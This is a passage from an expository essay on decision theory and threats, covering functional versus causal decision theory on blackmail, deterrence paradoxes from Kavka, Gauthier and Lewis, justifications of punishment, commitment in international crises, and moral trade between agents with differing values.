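The theories disagree differently about mechanical blackmail because here the agent's policy affects whether he suffers the harm. If the blackmailer is infallible, someone who would refuse never receives the letter. A commenter on Schwarz's post therefore objects that it makes no sense to blame FDT for losses in impossible situations. Schwarz replies that he has in mind a blackmailer who is extremely reliable but sometimes wrong.

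### How accurate must the blackmailer be?

Yudkowsky and Soares consider this version too. Suppose that the blackmailer wrongly sends a letter to someone who would refuse with probability 0.0009. A refuser then loses 900 dollars on average, while a payer always gets a letter and loses 1,000. The FDT agent refuses even when he is holding the letter and knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake. If the error rate were 0.11%, refusing would cost 1,100 dollars on average and he would pay. (The paper gives this figure as 0.011%, presumably a slip, since refusing would then cost only 110 dollars on average.)

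It is more natural to assume that the blackmailer can make mistakes in both directions. Let *e* be the probability that she misjudges a target, whether he would pay or refuse. Payers then get a letter with probability 1 − *e* and refusers with probability *e*. Refusing is the better policy when

1,000,000 × *e* < 1,000 × (1 − *e*)

which means that *e* must be less than 1 in 1,001, or just under 0.1%.

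| Chance of a wrong prediction | Average loss for a payer | Average loss for a refuser |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $999.90 | $100 |
| 0.09% | $999.10 | $900 |
| 0.11% | $998.90 | $1,100 |
| 1% | $990 | $10,000 |
| 5% | $950 | $50,000 |

More generally, if the blackmailer demands *d* and the harm to the target is *h*, refusing is better when *e* is less than *d*/(*d* + *h*). Small demands are therefore harder to refuse. If she asked for 1 dollar instead of 1,000, refusing would be the better policy only if she was wrong less than once in 1,000,001 predictions. So FDT is not a rule against ever paying, and an FDT agent might refuse a large demand but give in to a trivial one from the same blackmailer. (He might also do better by giving in only some of the time.)

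The blackmailer also needs to be confident that the target will pay. She gains 1,000 dollars if he pays and loses 1,000,000 if he refuses, so if she thinks he will pay with probability *q*, her expected profit is 1,000*q* − 1,000,000(1 − *q*). This is positive only when *q* is above 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%. Few people could be that sure about a stranger. If publication would cost her only 1,000 dollars, she would need to think only that he was more likely to pay than refuse. If it would cost her nothing, she could threaten people without predicting whether they would pay, so refusing would not protect anyone from being threatened.

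How sure she can be depends on how many people refuse as well as on how well she predicts them. Suppose she is wrong 5% of the time and has 10,000 potential targets, of whom 100 would refuse. She writes to everyone she expects to pay, which on average means 9,405 payers and 5 refusers. She collects 9,405,000 dollars and loses 5,000,000, so she makes a profit. In this population, it is much worse to be a refuser than a payer, as the last row of the table shows. But if 200 of them would refuse, she would write to 9,310 payers and 10 refusers and lose 690,000 dollars overall, so she has no reason to write to anybody.

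In this example, a few refusers can protect everyone else, but at first they suffer almost all of the losses. This supports the *planecrash* reader who thought refusing is worthwhile only in a society that has worked to make it so. It also means that even if a policy is good for ideal agents, an individual among people who mostly pay shouldn't necessarily adopt it.

### Already holding the letter

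Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, bases his main philosophical objection on a target who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer 1 dollar. The target is certain he will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing would be useless as a signal. Schwarz thinks the target would be insane not to pay. An FDT agent might reply that people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed, but Schwarz considers this irrelevant, because "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

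Defenders of FDT would rather appeal to results, since FDT agents lose less to accurate blackmailers. Schwarz answers that this depends on whom we compare. Among people with a letter, those who pay do better, but refusers may do better if we include people who never get one. Schwarz agrees that an engineer who wanted an agent to do well over its lifetime should care about the wider comparison. As a test of rationality, though, he prefers to ask which theory gives better results in a range of decision problems, however the agent came to face them, but he can't prove that this is the right test either.

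*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper 2020) simulates competition between FDT agents and CDT and EDT agents. Simulations like this can show which agents do well in a given environment, but more of them would not settle the dispute with Schwarz. He already accepts that selfish FDT agents might do better than selfish CDT agents in a world like ours, but he denies that this makes it rational to refuse.

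He also suggests that an agent can be made to resist blackmail by changing what it wants. If Donald is so proud that he would rather ruin himself and Stormy than submit, then refusing is his best option even under CDT. In mechanical blackmail, his pride would have to be worth more than 999,000 dollars to him, and the blackmailer would have to know this. An agent can therefore be safe from blackmail without following FDT, though this leaves open what someone who cares only about money should do.

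Schwarz argues that FDT can even make people worse off. In his example, a man knows that having a child would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than never have existed. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. An FDT agent in his place has the child, because if FDT led people not to have children, he would probably not exist. A CDT agent has no child and is happier. A defender of FDT can object that the CDT agent benefits from having a father who followed FDT. If the father had followed CDT, the son would probably not have been born. Whether FDT agents do worse thus depends on whether we assume that the father followed FDT in both cases.

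A reader commenting under Schwarz's post quotes a different defence by the LessWrong user dxu. Someone who seems to have received a blackmail demand might be the real target or a hypothetical version of him that the blackmailer is considering. If he is hypothetical, refusing will keep the real target safe. Schwarz replies that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. This seems right if the blackmailer is only thinking about him in the ordinary way, but less obviously so if she is running a detailed simulation.

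### A bomb in a box

A blackmail victim may have motives that confuse our intuitions, such as pride or a wish to see a wrongdoer fail. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) describes a case without such motives. The last person in the universe must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb, and taking it means she will burn slowly to death. The right box is empty, but taking it costs 100 dollars. A long-dead predictor simulated her and put the bomb in the left box only if the simulation took the right one. The predictor is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases, and it left a note saying it had predicted that she would take the right box.

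MacAskill says that an FDT agent takes the left box and burns to death. The agent reasons that people who would take the left box nearly always find it empty and save 100 dollars. This policy is better as long as she values avoiding that death at less than 100 trillion trillion dollars.

He thinks any plausible decision theory must avoid this result. He proposes a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, under which someone who knows for certain what each option will bring should choose the best one. FDT violates this principle both here and in mechanical blackmail, where a target holding the letter knows that paying will cost him $1,000 and refusing will cost him $1,000,000.

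Abram Demski, who works on theories of this kind, replied in the comments that we should judge a policy by the probabilities that held before the agent saw anything. MacAskill's description includes how often the predictor fails, which implies that things could have gone differently, and Demski thinks we can count those other possibilities. MacAskill had objected to this standard with the example of someone who expects to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, then tastes both and prefers hummus. If she judged by her initial expectations, she would choose avocado. Demski answers that the best policy by her initial expectations was to choose whichever she turned out to like.

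That resolves the sandwich example, because a policy can respond to evidence even if we score it without the evidence. It doesn't explain why a person looking at a bomb should care how well her policy would have done if there had been no bomb. Another commenter asks what the simulated person saw. If she saw an empty left box, the real person's situation is different, and even an updateless agent who sees a bomb will take the right box. MacAskill's objection therefore works only if the simulated person saw a bomb too.

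MacAskill also doubts that most predictions depend on an agent's decision procedure in the way that FDT requires. For example, someone might predict people's choices just by knowing that Scots tend to choose one way and the English another. The same point applies to blackmail, though his examples are about other choices. If a blackmailer picks her victims by nationality or income, a victim's reasoning doesn't affect whether she threatens him. An FDT agent should then treat any correlation between the two as a coincidence and pay, as a CDT agent would. Much real blackmail probably involves this kind of targeting.

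### Binding oneself in advance

MacAskill thinks we can keep what is attractive about FDT by judging dispositions separately from acts. A chess player wins by checkmating the opponent, but chooses moves with the help of rules such as not bringing the queen out too early. In the same way, causal decision theorists can say that paying is the right act even though the right sort of person to be is one who refuses. MacAskill rejects the phrase "rational irrationality" because the disposition is rational and only the act of refusing is irrational.

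Yudkowsky faced this criticism well before the paper on FDT. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, a LessWrong post, uses Parfit's threat-ignorer to argue that he conflates dispositions with choices. An agent may envy another's disposition for the rewards it brings without envying the choices that result from it. A commenter answered that if "rational" means anything other than having the best expected winnings, someone can always find a case where rational agents lose. This is true, but it does not favour refusing, because a CDT agent holding the letter also thinks he is choosing the act with the best expected winnings.

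Yudkowsky and Soares have a better argument, based on reflective stability. An agent's way of making decisions is reflectively stable if the agent would not want to replace it. A CDT agent who expects to meet the blackmailer would pay to be unable to follow CDT when the letter comes. An FDT agent doesn't want to switch to CDT for even an afternoon, even after the letter arrives, because he thinks blackmailers would target people like him more often if FDT allowed this. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that, as far as they know, FDT is stable in all fair problems.

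Stability is an advantage, particularly for an agent that can rewrite its own decision procedure. But as in the hitchhiker's case, a CDT agent can want to bind itself and still deny that it should act as if it had. The FDT agent is content to refuse because of how it imagines the alternatives, and FDT's critics dispute that way of imagining them.

Critics can add that he seems to think he controls the past. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that CDT agents have a similar problem. In a deterministic world, only one act is physically possible, yet a CDT agent has to imagine performing others. This is a fair reply to the charge of delusion, but it doesn't settle which alternatives to imagine.

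Some recent defenders of FDT's advice try to avoid the dispute by proposing that people make one general commitment now, to do whatever they would have wanted to commit to before each situation arose. They no longer claim that refusal is rational. Someone who has made this commitment refuses the blackmailer out of loyalty to her past self, much as someone who resolved to get up early gets up when the alarm rings. Parfit and MacAskill could accept most of this, since they already agree that it can be worth becoming someone who refuses. Whether people can keep such a resolution when their lives are at stake is a psychological question.

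The proposal and CDT still disagree about timing. Suppose a blackmailer studies her target on Monday, and he first considers committing to refuse threats on Tuesday. His decision on Tuesday can't causally affect her earlier prediction, so a CDT agent would not apply the commitment to her. An FDT agent would, provided that her prediction depended on how he reasons.

The critics are right that the benefits of being a refuser do not show that each refusal is rational, and nobody has found an argument for refusing once threatened that a causal decision theorist must accept. But the defenders are right that CDT is a poor guide to what an agent should be like when others can predict it well, and a CDT agent would agree if asked before the prediction was made. Both sides should therefore advise anyone who can still choose a policy before the blackmailer makes her prediction to become a refuser,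 if her predictions are accurate enough. They disagree only about a target who did not become a refuser in time or who was threatened despite being one, just as they disagree about a government whose nuclear deterrent has failed.

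## When is it right to carry out a punishment?

A government whose nuclear deterrent has failed can ask whether retaliating would serve its ends and whether it would be morally permissible. The answers can differ. A gang leader who maims an informer acts wrongly, even though doing so may protect him very effectively. A tenant who spends her savings on suing a crooked landlord does nothing wrong, but she may end up worse off. The easiest case to start with is one where punishing is plainly in the punisher's interest.

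### Punishment in a repeated game

Suppose two players play a prisoner's dilemma over and over, with no fixed end. In each round, both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The players care less about later rounds, so a payoff of 1 in the next round is worth δ now, a payoff of 1 in the round after that is worth δ², and so on. This δ is the discount factor, and it lies between 0 and 1. (It can also represent the chance that there will be another round.)

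Both players use permanent retaliation, which means that they cooperate until somebody defects and then defect forever. If nobody defects, each player gets

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

A player who defects now gets 5 immediately but only 1 in every later round, which adds up to

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

With a discount factor of δ, cooperating is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total and defecting is worth (5 − 4δ)/(1 − δ), so cooperating is at least as good when δ is at least 1/2. If δ is 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting is worth 14. If δ is 0.25, cooperating is worth 4 and defecting about 5.33, so the players are too impatient for the punishment to deter them.

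After a defection, each player expects the other to defect in every later round. A player who punishes gets 1 per round, while one who keeps cooperating alone gets 0. Punishing is therefore the better choice, and the policy is subgame perfect. By Schelling's definition, announcing it is a warning rather than a threat.

Permanent retaliation is still wasteful. Both players would get 3 per round instead of 1 if they agreed to start again, and if they expect to do that, the punishment deters somewhat less. A single accidental defection also ends cooperation for good. If the players are patient enough, they can deter defection with a milder policy, in which both defect for two rounds and then go back to cooperating. The original defector gains 2 at first and loses 2 in each of the next two rounds, so this deters her if δ + δ² is at least 1, which means δ must be at least about 0.62. With three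 rounds of punishment, the minimum is about 0.54.

All this depends on the players expecting further rounds. If both know which round is the last, neither can punish a defection in it, so both defect. They then have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and by backward induction they defect from the start. The landlord who evicts one tenant so that the others will pay expects many more rounds, but a country that has just lost most of its population to a nuclear attack may have no later rounds in which having retaliated would help it.

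### Intending to do wrong

Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, considers a nation in this position. It believes that only the prospect of nuclear retaliation will prevent a rival from attacking. It knows that retaliation would punish the leaders responsible and prevent them from dominating the postwar world. But retaliation would also kill many millions of innocent people and set back the world's recovery, and the fallout might destroy the human race. Kavka calls this a Special Deterrent Situation, which arises when an agent reasonably and correctly believes four things:

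1. To prevent an extremely harmful and unjust offence, he probably has to intend to harm innocent people if it occurs.
2. This intention would very likely prevent the offence.
3. The harm he threatens is very large, but not much larger than the harm of the offence.
4. If the offence occurred anyway, he would have conclusive moral reasons not to carry out the threat.

The first condition is that bluffing won't work, perhaps because the rival has good spies. Kavka admits that a bluff usually has a decent chance of working, so he expects few real cases to meet this condition. He adds that many writers on strategy think nuclear deterrence works only if the intention to retaliate is real.

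He then assumes that people should do whatever has the best expected consequences if doing otherwise risks a catastrophe involving serious injustice and there is only a small risk that they will do something inherently evil. It follows that the nation should form the intention to retaliate, though it would be wrong to act on it. This contradicts what Kavka calls the Wrongful Intentions Principle, which says that it is wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong. The principle is very plausible in ordinary cases. If a man sets out to murder someone, but his intended victim dies of a heart attack before he arrives, we think about as badly of him as of a murderer.

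Kavka answers that intentions normally matter because of the acts they lead to, but a deterrent intention also affects what other people do. If it deters them, the occasion for acting on it never arises. Someone can also want to have a deterrent intention without wanting to act on it, unlike a would-be murderer, who wants to kill.

The strength of this answer depends on how much the intention to retaliate reduces the risk of attack. Suppose an attack would kill 100 million people and retaliation would kill another 100 million. With no intention to retaliate, the chance of an attack is 10%, so 10 million people die on average. If the intention reduces the chance to 1%, the average falls to 2 million. But if it only reduces the chance to 6%, the average rises to 12 million. When the two harms are equal, the intention must more than halve the risk to save lives on average.

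Kavka's second paradox is that a rational and morally good person cannot form the intention to retaliate, even when forming it would be right. He later illustrated this with the "toxin puzzle". A rich scholar who is very good at detecting intentions will pay you a million dollars at midnight if you then intend to drink a toxin the next morning. The toxin will make you ill for a day. By morning you will either have the money or not, so you will have no reason to drink the toxin. Since you know this in advance, it is hard to see how you could intend to drink it, however much you want the money. Someone who sees conclusive reasons against retaliating is in the same position, but a vengeful person could easily form the intention to retaliate.

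The third paradox follows from the second. A good leader may have to make himself worse, for example by undergoing re-education that will leave him vengeful. For the same reason, a leader who is already vengeful may have a duty not to reform. The philosopher Thomas Nagel had called it incoherent to sacrifice one's moral integrity justifiably, since a justified act preserves one's integrity. Kavka replies that a person can do nothing wrong in starting a process that will later make him less virtuous.

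Restricting the Wrongful Intentions Principle would remove the first paradox, and Kavka thinks we should probably do so if we consider that paradox alone. He finds the other two harder to accept and doesn't claim to have a solution. The philosopher Anthony Kenny used the principle to argue that nuclear deterrence is immoral because it involves a conditional intention to kill innocent people. His position is consistent, but it could mean accepting a much greater risk of a massacre to avoid intending one.

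### Gauthier's argument and Lewis's reply

David Gauthier, whose view of rationality Parfit attacked with the coconut case, tried to remove the conflict by arguing that it can be rational to retaliate. *Retaliation Rationalized* (MacIntosh 1991) reconstructs Gauthier's 1984 argument. Intending to retaliate is the best way to achieve one's aims, so it is rational. Nobody can rationally intend an irrational act. Retaliating must therefore be rational too, at least if the situation after the attack is the one the agent foresaw when he formed the intention.

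Gauthier judges whether an act is rational by the usefulness of the disposition behind it. This may look like arguing that something must be true because it would be useful if it were, but he replies that rationality, unlike truth, can depend on usefulness in this way. Mark Vorobej objected that the best disposition changes. Before an attack, it is best to be disposed to retaliate, but afterwards it is best not to be, because there is nothing left to deter. Gauthier thought that reconsidering after the attack would count the harm of failed deterrence twice, because the agent had already allowed for it. MacIntosh sides with Vorobej, because the original calculation included a chance that deterrence would succeed, and that chance has now gone.

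In *Devil's bargains and the real world*, the philosopher David Lewis (1984) argues that forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are different acts, so we can consistently approve of one and condemn the other. Gauthier disagreed, saying that anyone who accepts a deterrent policy cannot consistently reject the acts it requires. Lewis applies his argument to both morality and rationality.

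Lewis extends this answer to people. An officer who forms the intention to retaliate may be protecting his country in the best way possible, but he is also ready to massacre people who have no say in what their government does. Lewis calls him a strange mixture of good and evil and thinks that nobody needs to reach an overall verdict on him, except perhaps a God who has to send him to heaven or hell.

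In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) gave up part of his earlier argument. In one of the two stories he compares, a farmer who is about to retire to Florida needs his neighbour's help with the harvest and promises to help her in return. When her turn comes, he will gain nothing by helping and will lose time, but he will still be better off than if he had made no promise and harvested alone. Gauthier thinks it is rational for him to keep the promise. By similar reasoning, Gauthier would drink the toxin, since a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither.

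In the other story, the farmer threatens to stop maintaining a lane that he and his neighbour share unless she keeps helping. If she stops anyway and he carries out the threat, he will have no usable lane, which is worse for him than if he had never threatened her and had maintained it alone. Gauthier concludes that carrying out a single failed threat is normally irrational, and that a rational person who knows this cannot sincerely make such a threat.

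A policy of making threats can still be rational. Suppose a firm has a policy of retaliating against competitors who cut their prices. The policy saves it $10,000 in each of nine markets but fails in a tenth, where retaliating would cost it $30,000. Even after retaliating, the firm would be $60,000 better off than if it had never adopted the policy, so on Gauthier's revised view it should retaliate. If retaliating would cost it a million dollars, it should not. Gauthier therefore rules out "apocalyptic" threats, which would do the threatener more harm if carried out than the policy had done it good. This seems to rule out much of nuclear deterrence, including the kind he had defended ten years earlier.

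The revised view is more plausible, but Lewis's objection still applies. The firm keeps the 90,000 dollars it has already saved whether or not it retaliates in the tenth market. Gauthier would answer that a firm planning to reconsider at that point could never have sincerely adopted the policy. That would make this the same dispute as the one over FDT and blackmail. Brams and Kilgour, who use game theory to study deterrence, accept Gauthier's 1984 calculation only when the retaliator has committed itself in advance and will certainly carry out its threat.

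MacIntosh's solution is to change what the agent wants. If an agent who wants to minimise harm can best do so by coming to prefer retaliation, he should acquire that preference, and it will be rational for him to act on it if the attack comes. Lewis considers a similar change and points out that the new desire would conflict with the agent's other desires, so acting on it would be rational only in a minimal sense. Kroon, in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, raises the possibility that no genuinely rational agent can have senseless revenge as an end. Even if MacIntosh is right that retaliating would be rational, it would still kill the same innocent people.

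### What a commander would know

Kavka's fourth condition requires the agent to know that retaliation would be wrong. Lewis thinks no real commander could know this. After a large nuclear attack, a president might know roughly where some of the bombs had exploded, but not how many people would survive or how many missiles the enemy had left. A counterattack might destroy those missiles, or stop the war before everything was lost. It might also provoke another attack. Lewis thinks it could be right to launch a counterattack under such uncertainty, even if it later proved useless.

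If so, a government can intend to retaliate only when it would be right, and only as much as would be right, and there is no paradox. Lewis thinks this intention is enough to deter an enemy, because even a counterattack aimed only at missiles would do terrible damage, and the enemy could not be sure the retaliation would stop there. He notes that Stalin was deterred by a far smaller arsenal than the United States had by 1984.

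Kavka and Kenny suggested that a worse threat must remain in the background. If the enemy fired everything it had at cities, the only possible response would be revenge, and the prospect of this revenge may keep smaller wars from growing. Lewis replied that the country under attack could not tell that the enemy had fired everything. He knew that American war plans included "massive attack options", but he thought a government could frighten its enemies with such plans without intending to use them.

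Another worry is that planning for useful retaliation means preparing to fight a nuclear war. Amadae (2018), in *Computable Rationality, NUTS, and the Nuclear Leviathan*, argues that American strategy sought credibility this way and made nuclear war more likely. Lewis admits that he sounds uncomfortably like the strategists who thought such a war could be won. But he wants to keep a counterattack possible because he doubts anyone's predictions, including theirs, and that reason doesn't commit him to building more weapons.

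Lewis's argument makes Kavka's paradoxes less relevant to nuclear policy, but it doesn't solve them. The argument also depends on how much a commander could find out. With better sensors and communications, he might learn that his country was beyond saving, and then he would face the choice Kavka described.

### From self-defence to prison

In *The Right to Threaten and the Right to Punish*, Quinn (1985) tries to justify criminal punishment by deriving the right to punish from the right to threaten. On his view, people have a right to threaten potential attackers with punishment because they have a right to protect themselves. This reverses the natural assumption that a state may threaten criminals with prison because it would be entitled to imprison them.

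Quinn asks us to imagine machines that detect crimes and automatically punish the people who commit them. Nobody can stop a machine once a crime has triggered it. Installing one is a little like putting spikes on a garden wall. A burglar who sees the spikes and climbs over anyway has little ground to complain if he gets cut. The machine hurts him after the burglary instead of during it, but it protects the householder in much the same way, by giving burglars a reason to stay away. Quinn argues that if such a machine would not violate the burglar's rights, then a system of courts and prisons that imposes the same penalty does not violate them either.

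Replacing the machine with a judge is the most doubtful step. Unlike the machine, the judge chooses to harm someone, and does so after it is too late to prevent the crime. Lewis's distinction between forming an intention and acting on it applies here too. Farrell, in *Justification of Deterrent Violence*, defends deterrence by appealing to earlier threats, but admits it is far from obvious how having threatened someone helps to justify harming her. A warning alone is not enough, since putting up a sign that says he will shoot anybody who walks on his lawn does not give a man the right to do so.

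Finkelstein, in *Threats and Preemptive Practices*, describes a case that seems to support Quinn. A police officer may not kill a fleeing suspect merely to prevent his escape, since the law presumes him innocent. Yet many people think she may threaten to shoot him and, in at least some cases, do so if he keeps running. The United States Supreme Court allows her to shoot only if she has probable cause to think he is dangerous. That restriction weakens the example, because shooting a dangerous suspect might be justified as protecting other people, whether or not she had threatened him.

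In *Fortifying the Self-Defense Justification of Punishment*, Cogley (2017) tries to answer several objections that the philosopher David Boonin has raised to deriving punishment from self-defence. Boonin argues that the theory would justify punishing innocent people and punishing offenders disproportionately. For example, threatening a burglar's children might deter him better than threatening him, and a death penalty for parking offences might deter so well that the state never had to use it. He also argues that the theory has trouble accounting for mitigating excuses and doesn't explain why we may harm offenders intentionally.

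Cogley thinks that a suitable version of the theory avoids all these objections. Such a version could start from the ordinary limits of self-defence, which forbid harming bystanders to frighten an attacker and forbid using more force than is necessary or proportionate. The penalty the state would actually impose has to be proportionate, however unlikely it is to be imposed, because even if illegal parking carried a severe penalty, somebody would eventually do it by mistake. Necessity is harder to apply, because punishing a burglar is never necessary to prevent the burglary he has already committed. The requirement therefore has to apply when the state makes the threat. The state should threaten the mildest penalty that would give people adequate protection, much as two or three rounds of retaliation can be enough for patient players in the repeated game.

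These limits rule out the crucifixion of tax evaders in *planecrash*, which the simplest form of the fairness test allowed. They also prevent Quinn's argument from justifying nuclear retaliation against cities, since most of the victims would have had no part in the attack and could not have avoided the penalty by obeying the warning.

Quinn objects that punishing one burglar to discourage others uses him as a means to other people's safety. On his account, the threat the burglar ignored justifies the punishment. Otsuka (1996), in *Quinn on punishment and using persons as means*, argues that the right of self-protection gives Quinn no reason to exclude punishment for the sake of deterrence. If Otsuka is right, the judge has a reason to act that does not depend on the past, and the one-off case becomes more like the repeated game. Even if Quinn is right, he has shown at most that punishing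 does not wrong the offender, and a state might still have no good reason to punish someone when doing so would protect nobody.

Miotto argues in *Don't Feel Threatened by Law* that legal systems rarely threaten citizens. This would be a problem for Quinn if he needed the law to threaten people as a robber does, but he probably needs only a penalty that people know about and can avoid.

### Tied hands in international crises

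Governments have sometimes claimed to have machines like Quinn's. Slantchev reports that Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, told the Americans that Soviet rockets would fly automatically if fighting broke out over Berlin. Strategists have also discussed less drastic ways of removing a choice, such as a president leaving treaties to a more hawkish legislature or a general burning the bridges behind his army.

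The advantage is the same as that of throwing away the steering wheel in Chicken. In Slantchev's version of the game, where winning is worth 1 and a disaster is worth −5 to each side, a side that keeps its options open gets −0.2 on average. If it visibly makes itself unable to back down, it gets 1.

American troops in Western Europe served a similar purpose during the Cold War. They were too few to defeat the Soviet army, but an invasion would have had to kill tens of thousands of them, after which an American president could hardly have stayed out of the war. For a time, the United States also kept many of its nuclear bombers in the air. In a crisis they flew towards their targets but waited outside Soviet territory. They had to turn back unless they received an explicit order to attack. This protected against a radio failure starting a war, and it left the final decision to a person.

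The political scientist Dan Reiter argues in a recent book that governments very rarely give up that decision. According to a short review by Kristian Skrede Gleditsch, Reiter finds essentially no cases in which brinkmanship (deliberately running a risk of war that neither side fully controls) won concessions, and no cases of war through inadvertent escalation. Alliance treaties usually leave their members room to stay out of a war, and states seldom let computers start a war or let madmen come to power. Reiter thinks this is because leaders are generally careful and avoid risky tactics.

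Gleditsch is also sceptical about "audience costs", the idea that leaders can make threats credible by issuing them publicly, because voters will punish them for backing down. He considers it a warning sign that clear examples are so hard to find, and suggests studying when the public supports leaders who stay out of wars.

If Reiter is right, commitment is much less common in international politics than Schelling's theory suggests. Leaders who have not committed themselves must still choose after an attack whether to retaliate, so the moral problem remains. They are also in the position Lewis recommends, where they can decide what would be right once they know more.

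Defenders of Schelling could reply that the most successful threats leave little evidence. If the troops in Europe prevented an invasion, historians can see only that none took place, and they would see the same if the Soviets had never planned one. This is a reasonable defence of deterrence, but it works less well for brinkmanship used to compel, because a target who gives in has to do something that historians can see.

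In Slantchev's simplified account of the Cuban missile crisis, the American blockade worked by leaving the Soviets to choose between backing down and taking the next step towards war. They withdrew their missiles, but President Kennedy had also promised not to invade Cuba and had privately agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey, so the crisis ended partly through a trade.

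## What can agents with incompatible values gain from trade?

The American and Soviet governments could settle the Cuban missile crisis partly through a trade because each wanted things besides the other's defeat, including survival. If every gain for one had been an equal loss for the other, no trade would have been acceptable to both.

### Opposed values

Suppose Alice and Bob have strictly opposed values, meaning that their utilities, in suitable units, always add up to the same number, say 100. When Alice gets 60, Bob gets 40. Anything that raises her utility lowers his, so every outcome is Pareto-optimal. Gambles don't allow a Pareto improvement either, because Alice's and Bob's expected utilities also add up to 100.

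People can easily mistake ordinary conflict for this extreme case. Suppose two people are dividing 100 dollars, and the utility of each is the square root of the dollars they receive. They rank the possible divisions in opposite orders, but both would rather split the money evenly than toss a coin for all of it. An even split gives each a utility of about 7.07, while the coin toss gives each an expected utility of 5.

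People with completely opposed values can't agree that waste is bad. If two armies each lose 1,000 soldiers and the front line doesn't move, most commanders on both sides will regret the battle, but if the two sides' values were completely opposed, at least one side would have no reason to regret it. Real enemies rarely disagree about everything. Ord (2015) points out in *Moral Trade* that even people with diametrically opposed views on one issue can trade if they agree about something else.

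### Different concerns, diminishing returns and risk

The simplest reason to trade is that people care about different things. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines deep ecologists and animal welfarists racing to build the first artificial general intelligence, which will let the winner impose its values on the future. The deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, while the animal welfarists would eliminate most wildlife habitats to prevent suffering. Each side has an even chance of winning, so if winning is worth 100 and losing is worth 0, the race has an expected value of 50 for each.

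The ecologists care more about the variety of species and large, majestic animals than about the number of cockroaches. The welfarists could therefore propose to remove 60% of suffering wild animals, starting with the ones the ecologists would miss least. Tomasik supposes that the ecologists would find this about 60% as good as winning. Both sides would be certain to get about 60% of the value of winning, instead of an expected 50%.

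This deal also relies on diminishing returns. Each side satisfies its most important concerns first, so the first half of the future is worth more to it than the second half. Diminishing returns can make compromise worthwhile even when both sides want exactly the same thing, as with the 100 dollars.

Agents with increasing returns to resources would rather gamble for everything than split it. Tomasik describes one that thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. If *M* is all the matter available, half of it for certain is worth *M*²/4 to this agent, but a 50% chance of getting all of it is worth *M*²/2. He thinks such agents are rare. Two of them could still gain by agreeing to toss a coin instead of racing, if the race would use up a lot of resources.

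Agents can also gain from trade when their attitudes to risk differ. Suppose Alice has no money except a ticket with a 50% chance of paying 100 dollars, and her utility is again the square root of her dollars. The ticket is worth the same to her as 25 dollars in cash. Bob cares only about the expected payout, so he values the ticket at 50 dollars. Both gain if he buys it for any price in between.

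### Trading over moral disagreements

Ord uses "moral trade" to mean trade made possible by differences in people's moral views. In his main example, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares a lot about animals and somewhat less about global poverty. Paul gives 10% of his income to fight poverty and thinks animals don't matter morally. Neither persuades the other, but Paul agrees to become a vegetarian if Victoria gives 1% of her income to the poor. Giving up meat is a slight inconvenience for Paul, and it sends several hundred dollars a year to a cause he cares about. Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering at a modest cost.

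*Ethics trading* (Kaufman, 2015) describes a real trade of this kind between Kaufman and a vegan friend who missed cheese. Kaufman sometimes passes up meat he would otherwise have eaten, and in exchange the friend eats some cheese.

People can also trade by agreeing to redirect money they would have spent opposing each other. In another of Ord's examples, Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a gun-rights charity, and Christopher is about to give $1,000 to a gun-control charity. If the donations would cancel out, both would rather send the $2,000 to Oxfam. They could trade even if the sums differed. If Christopher had planned to give $10,000, they could each redirect $1,000 to Oxfam, and he could still give $9,000 to gun control.

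They also needn't agree about whose charity is more effective. If each thinks their own is twice as effective as the other's, each sees the two planned donations as equivalent to a single gift of 500 dollars to their own side. Each would prefer to send the 2,000 dollars to Oxfam if they think a dollar there does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own charity.

Sometimes no simple deal is better for both sides, but a lottery can be. Suppose two people can spend an afternoon on separate projects or team up on one of them. Working separately is worth 6 to each. Teaming up is worth 10 to the person whose project they choose and 5 to the other, so each would lose by simply joining the other's project. But if they toss a coin and both work on the winner's project, each can expect 7.5 on average. Any lottery that picks her project between 20% and 80% of the time, and his otherwise,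 beats working separately for both of them. Ord also suggests alternating projects if the situation will recur, or having one person redirect some charitable donations to the other's cause.

Despite these possibilities, moral trade is uncommon, though vote-swapping websites have attracted thousands of users in American elections. In 2000, a Gore supporter in a safe state could vote for Ralph Nader in return for a Nader supporter's vote for Al Gore in a swing state. In 2012, a website called Repledge was going to match donations to the Democrats against donations to the Republicans and send the money to charity instead. It closed before it made any trades, which Ord attributes to unresolved legal questions about political donations.

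Tomasik offers several explanations for the lack of such schemes. Each side may overrate its own effectiveness, or the less effective side may reject any ratio other than one to one because accepting it would mean admitting that it is less effective. Some donors may care more about showing which side they are on than about changing policy. Opposed charities also may not cancel each other out, since Planned Parenthood, for example, lobbies but also provides services. He also notes that offering people money to give up something they consider sacred tends to make them less willing to compromise, although they may give it up for something else they hold sacred.

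Ord thinks the main practical obstacle is trust. Victoria has to believe both that Paul isn't secretly eating meat and that he wouldn't have become a vegetarian anyway. Inspections, or a deposit that Paul would forfeit for cheating, might help with the first problem. But contract law can't establish what Paul would otherwise have done, and he may not know himself. This second problem rarely arises in ordinary shopping, because a greengrocer plainly wouldn't have given Victoria the vegetables for free.

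Moral trade could also reward bad behaviour. Someone might start eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. By the response test, he is making a threat, since he would have no reason to eat the meat if he couldn't get anyone to pay. Ord replies that people would stop offering such deals if they thought the offers did more harm than good. That probably protects against the worst results, but it also rules out some honest trades.

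### Goods that everyone values a little

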